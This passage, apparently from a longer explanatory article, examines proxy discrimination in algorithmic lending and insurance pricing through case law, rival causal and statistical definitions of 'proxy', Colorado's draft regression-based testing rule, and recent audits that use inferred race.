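*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* derives two conditions from cases like *Dekker*. The feature must be inextricably linked to the protected attribute and must significantly influence the decision.

British courts interpret the link strictly and require everyone the rule disadvantages to have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people who had reached state retirement age into its swimming pool free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay and women of the same age did not. The rule disadvantaged only some men, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man, which was enough for direct discrimination. The Court of Justice is more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on large religious and political signs may be direct discrimination because some religions require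 a head covering, although people can also wear large signs for political reasons.

Courts often ask whether the claimant would have had the feature "but for" the protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* concludes that they require a deterministic link between the two for direct discrimination, whereas a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. A postcode would rarely meet the stricter test. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that even a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic origin. A bank that charges by postcode would therefore probably face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it could try to justify. Features that fail the stricter test separately may still meet it together. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, a rule that favours graduates who entered before then favours only men.

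Definition 3 is broader than the legal test. The salary-only bank fails it because neighbourhood affects salary, but a court looking for the criteria the bank applied would find only salary. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* warns that something in the background of a decision is not necessarily a reason for it. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. The employee argued that she would not have been dismissed but for her sex. The tribunal held that the reason was the break-up.

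### Rival meanings of "proxy"

Tschantz separates whether a feature can stand in for the protected attribute from whether a model uses that feature. Many writers say a feature can stand in for the attribute if the two are correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues instead require a directed path from the attribute to the proxy, and they measure use by the total effect of intervening on the proxy. Other writers look at the decision-maker's intentions.

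Tschantz uses an example based on Walmart to separate these meanings. Suppose an employer wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs, so it prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. This willingness is a proxy in the statistical sense because it correlates with low costs, and in the intentional sense because the employer chose it to screen out costly workers. But good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, so willingness is not a descendant of low costs and cannot be a proxy in the 2017 sense. If the protected attribute were health itself, willingness would be a descendant and people could label it a proxy.

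Researchers also disagree about what it means to use a proxy. Anupam Datta and his co-authors say that a model uses a feature if changing that feature alone can change the output. This criterion resembles the individual variant in Definition 4 and conflicts with Definition 3 in the same cases.

Tschantz finds correlation alone too broad a definition of a proxy. A genetic test for the sickle cell allele correlates with race, but someone using it to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz therefore count something as a proxy only if it is useful because of its association with the protected attribute. The postcode in the first lending example fits this definition, because it helps to predict the officers' rates only when the applicant's race is unknown.

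### Colorado's comparison of coefficients

Colorado's draft rule for life insurers turns this idea into a test. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) dates the draft to September 27, 2023, two years after the state passed the underlying law. The rule concerns insurers who use outside consumer data, such as credit histories and purchasing habits. The text of the draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, describes the procedure:

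1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from their name and address. The required method, BIFSG, combines how common a first name, a surname and a place of residence are in each racial group.
2. It regresses approvals and premiums on estimated race. It may control for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use. Testing stops here unless a gap is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.
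3. It fits two more regressions with all the underwriting variables, one without race and one with it. If the coefficient on any outside data differs between the two, the insurer must treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

The second step measures conditional demographic parity, or equal average outcomes among people with the same values of the control variables. This criterion is observational, and tobacco use plays much the same role in it as a resolving variable.

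The third step is meant to find features that stand in for race, but it can miss them because it uses the insurer's own decisions. In the first lending example, if race and postcode have a correlation of 0.6, the postcode's coefficient for the officers is −0.6 when the regression leaves out race and zero when it includes race. But the bank that deleted race charges b − X − 0.6P, which is an exact function of salary and postcode, so adding race to the regression changes nothing and the test misses the postcode.

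The table applies the same comparison to two predictors from the worked example, where neighbourhood also affects salary.

| Decision rule | Postcode coefficient without race | Postcode coefficient with race | Change under do(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers: b − X − A | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank that deleted race: b − X − 0.6P | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Salary-only bank: 1.57X | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 2017 constraint: 1.75X − 0.875P | −0.875 | −0.875 | 0 |

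The comparison flags the postcode only for the officers, who ignore it, and clears both banks whose scores would change if people moved. Real premiums are rarely exact linear functions of the variables in the regression, so most coefficients would shift at least slightly. The draft sets no minimum size for the shift, so an insurer that reached the third step might have to remove or correct almost any outside variable.

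Colorado has not adopted the draft, but its governance rule requires insurers to correct any unfair racial discrimination that quantitative testing detects. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended this rule from life insurers to car and health insurers on October 15, 2025, while the testing standards were still under consideration. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* explains that life insurers had already asked how to report on undefined tests. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued its guidance on June 10, 2026. Insurers in all three lines may omit the description of testing from their annual reports until the state adopts a testing rule.

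### Auditing the prices of car insurance

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found an error in how auditors usually test whether adding race to a regression changes a coefficient. Auditors treat the regressions with and without race as if they came from independent samples, but both use the same prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose the two estimates each have a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99. The usual formula gives their difference a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The correct formula subtracts 2 × 0.99 × 10² under the root, which leaves about 1.4. A shift of 5 is then 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 0.35.

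Huang and Hooker applied their correction to quotes from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. They flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and changed the coefficient by more than 10%. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers and the corrected formula flagged 16. (The abstract describes the shift as significant for all 34, but a later passage says that the correction made it significant for 17.)

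Huang and Hooker also tested conditional demographic parity, and an insurer passed only if there was positive evidence that its gap was within a tolerance. All 34 insurers failed. Premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in mostly non-white zip codes than in white ones, after controls for average claims costs and for location in Chicago. The insurance industry disputes whether those average costs reflect each company's risks, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method.

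Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Changing only the zip code tests the arrow P → R and leaves out any effect of the neighbourhood on people's credit or driving records.

### Audits that infer race

Insurers who follow Colorado's draft would be using guesses about race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the effect of such guesses with records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code, and then inferred race with BIFSG. Of the people BIFSG labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. It labelled about a third of Black voters as white.

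The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. The middle column shows what the gap would be if the errors only mixed up the groups and were otherwise unrelated to premiums.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mislabelling narrows the gaps. Some of the people labelled Black are white, so the group labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than white voters instead of $2.66. The group labelled white would pay $0.37 more than white voters, because it includes some people who are not white. The gap between the two labelled groups would therefore be $1.71.

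The gap under inferred race is twice as large because the errors depend on where people live. BIFSG uses addresses, so it is more likely to label a white person Black in a mostly Black zip code, and a Black person white in a mostly white one. The inferred labels therefore track differences in premiums between zip codes more closely than race itself does. After controlling for age, gender and the income, poverty and unemployment of each zip code, the gap for Black voters was still larger under inferred race ($2.27) than under reported race ($1.74).

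This also matters for Colorado's third step. Estimated race depends partly on the address, so adding the estimate to a regression can shift the coefficient on a location variable even if race played no part in the insurer's decisions.

### Logical and probabilistic definitions

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, define proxies using logical deduction instead of correlation. A feature is a proxy if there is some context in which knowing its value lets one deduce the protected attribute, and the context and background knowledge alone do not.

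Sonna and Grastien illustrate this with ten yes-or-no features from the German credit data, in which all the applicants who were single and wanted a car loan were men. A model approves an applicant called Yahya, and one set of facts that guarantees his approval includes being single and wanting a car loan. The set does not mention gender, but Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination because only men in the data fit it. They also prove that when a proxy like this exists, one can build two models that make the same decision about every real applicant, even though only one of them uses gender.

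Like the EU's test for direct discrimination, this definition requires near certainty. If 95% of the people in a postcode are non-white, the postcode does not establish the race of any one of them. The definition also depends heavily on the background knowledge. Single women do buy cars, even if none appear in this dataset. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives a similar example from the Adult census data, where all 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. According to the paper, a court would be unlikely to accept this as an inextricable link, because the number is small and there is no causal explanation.

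Sharma uses probabilities instead. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal parts of the population, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. The feature is a proxy if that share reaches

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the analyst requires. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population and 83% for one that makes up a fifth. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups. It would require B to be about 614 for a group with a 3% share.

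In California census data, 12% of people were in the category "some other race", compared with 29% of those without a high-school diploma. That 29% exceeds the 28% threshold at B = 3, so education counted as a proxy. Removing education reduced an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One setting of Sharma's correction lowered the highest share to 16% and avoided about three-quarters of that loss in AUC.

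Sharma's test measures capacity, but it does not show whether a model uses the feature or what would happen under an intervention. It also allows a judgment similar to labeling a variable as resolving. Credit scores, for example, differ between racial groups, but lenders have agreed to accept them. Sharma suggests using such features as reference points when choosing B.

### Text from language models

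Sharma proposes extending the test to language models. A classifier would estimate whether a user's text reveals that they belong to a group, for instance through dialect, and a second system would rewrite the text before it reaches the model. This is only a proposal so far, and rewriting could change what the user meant.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, work on the output instead. In their example, an analyst wants invented stories about job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each person's sex and age, and the language model fills in education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep any effect that passes through education.

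Their method extracts the relevant variables from the request and uses population data to estimate a causal graph of how they are related. The user then chooses which effects to remove and which variables to exempt as a business necessity. The method adjusts the population model to match these choices, draws a person's attributes from it and has the language model write them into a story. If the user supplies a salary and asks for the person's sex, the method removes the chosen effects before calculating how likely each sex is at that salary.

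A path is exempt if it contains at least one business-necessity variable, just as one resolving variable is enough to block a path in Definition 1. Okanović and colleagues also add a condition so that the permitted effects can be determined from data. If a variable is exempt, any cause of it that the protected attribute affects should be exempt too. In the lending graph, a bank that exempted salary would also have to exempt the postcode. Without stronger assumptions, it could not label salary as resolving and postcode as a proxy, which is the combination on which the skeptic's and the benevolent criteria conflict.

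Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models in three real-world settings and on one synthetic dataset with known causal effects. Their formal guarantee covers removing all discriminatory effects in the population model, which is simpler than removing some and keeping others.

### Why regulators rely on regressions

None of these tests applies Definition 3 or fits a predictor under the 2017 constraints. Okanović and colleagues come closest to the skeptic's criterion, but they remove effects of the protected attribute and do not intervene on a proxy.

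To run a regression, a regulator needs only a company's decisions and its records about applicants, and can compare the result with a threshold such as 5%. To apply Definition 3, the regulator would also need a causal graph and an estimate of how the proxy affects other features, and the company could dispute both. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* notes that looking at effects on groups avoids difficult questions about causation and how a model works.

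Missing data on race also make the causal approach harder to apply. As Xin and colleagues explain, US rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages, so regulators inferred it in a series of car loan cases that began in 2013. Errors in inferred race would distort the 2017 constraint as well, because estimating β requires controlling for race.

Anyone who tests for discrimination with a regression still has to make a moral choice about which influences to excuse. Colorado's draft lets insurers control for tobacco use, but not income, when they measure the racial gap in premiums. If race affects both, insurers can leave out the part of the gap that comes from smoking but must count the part that comes from income.
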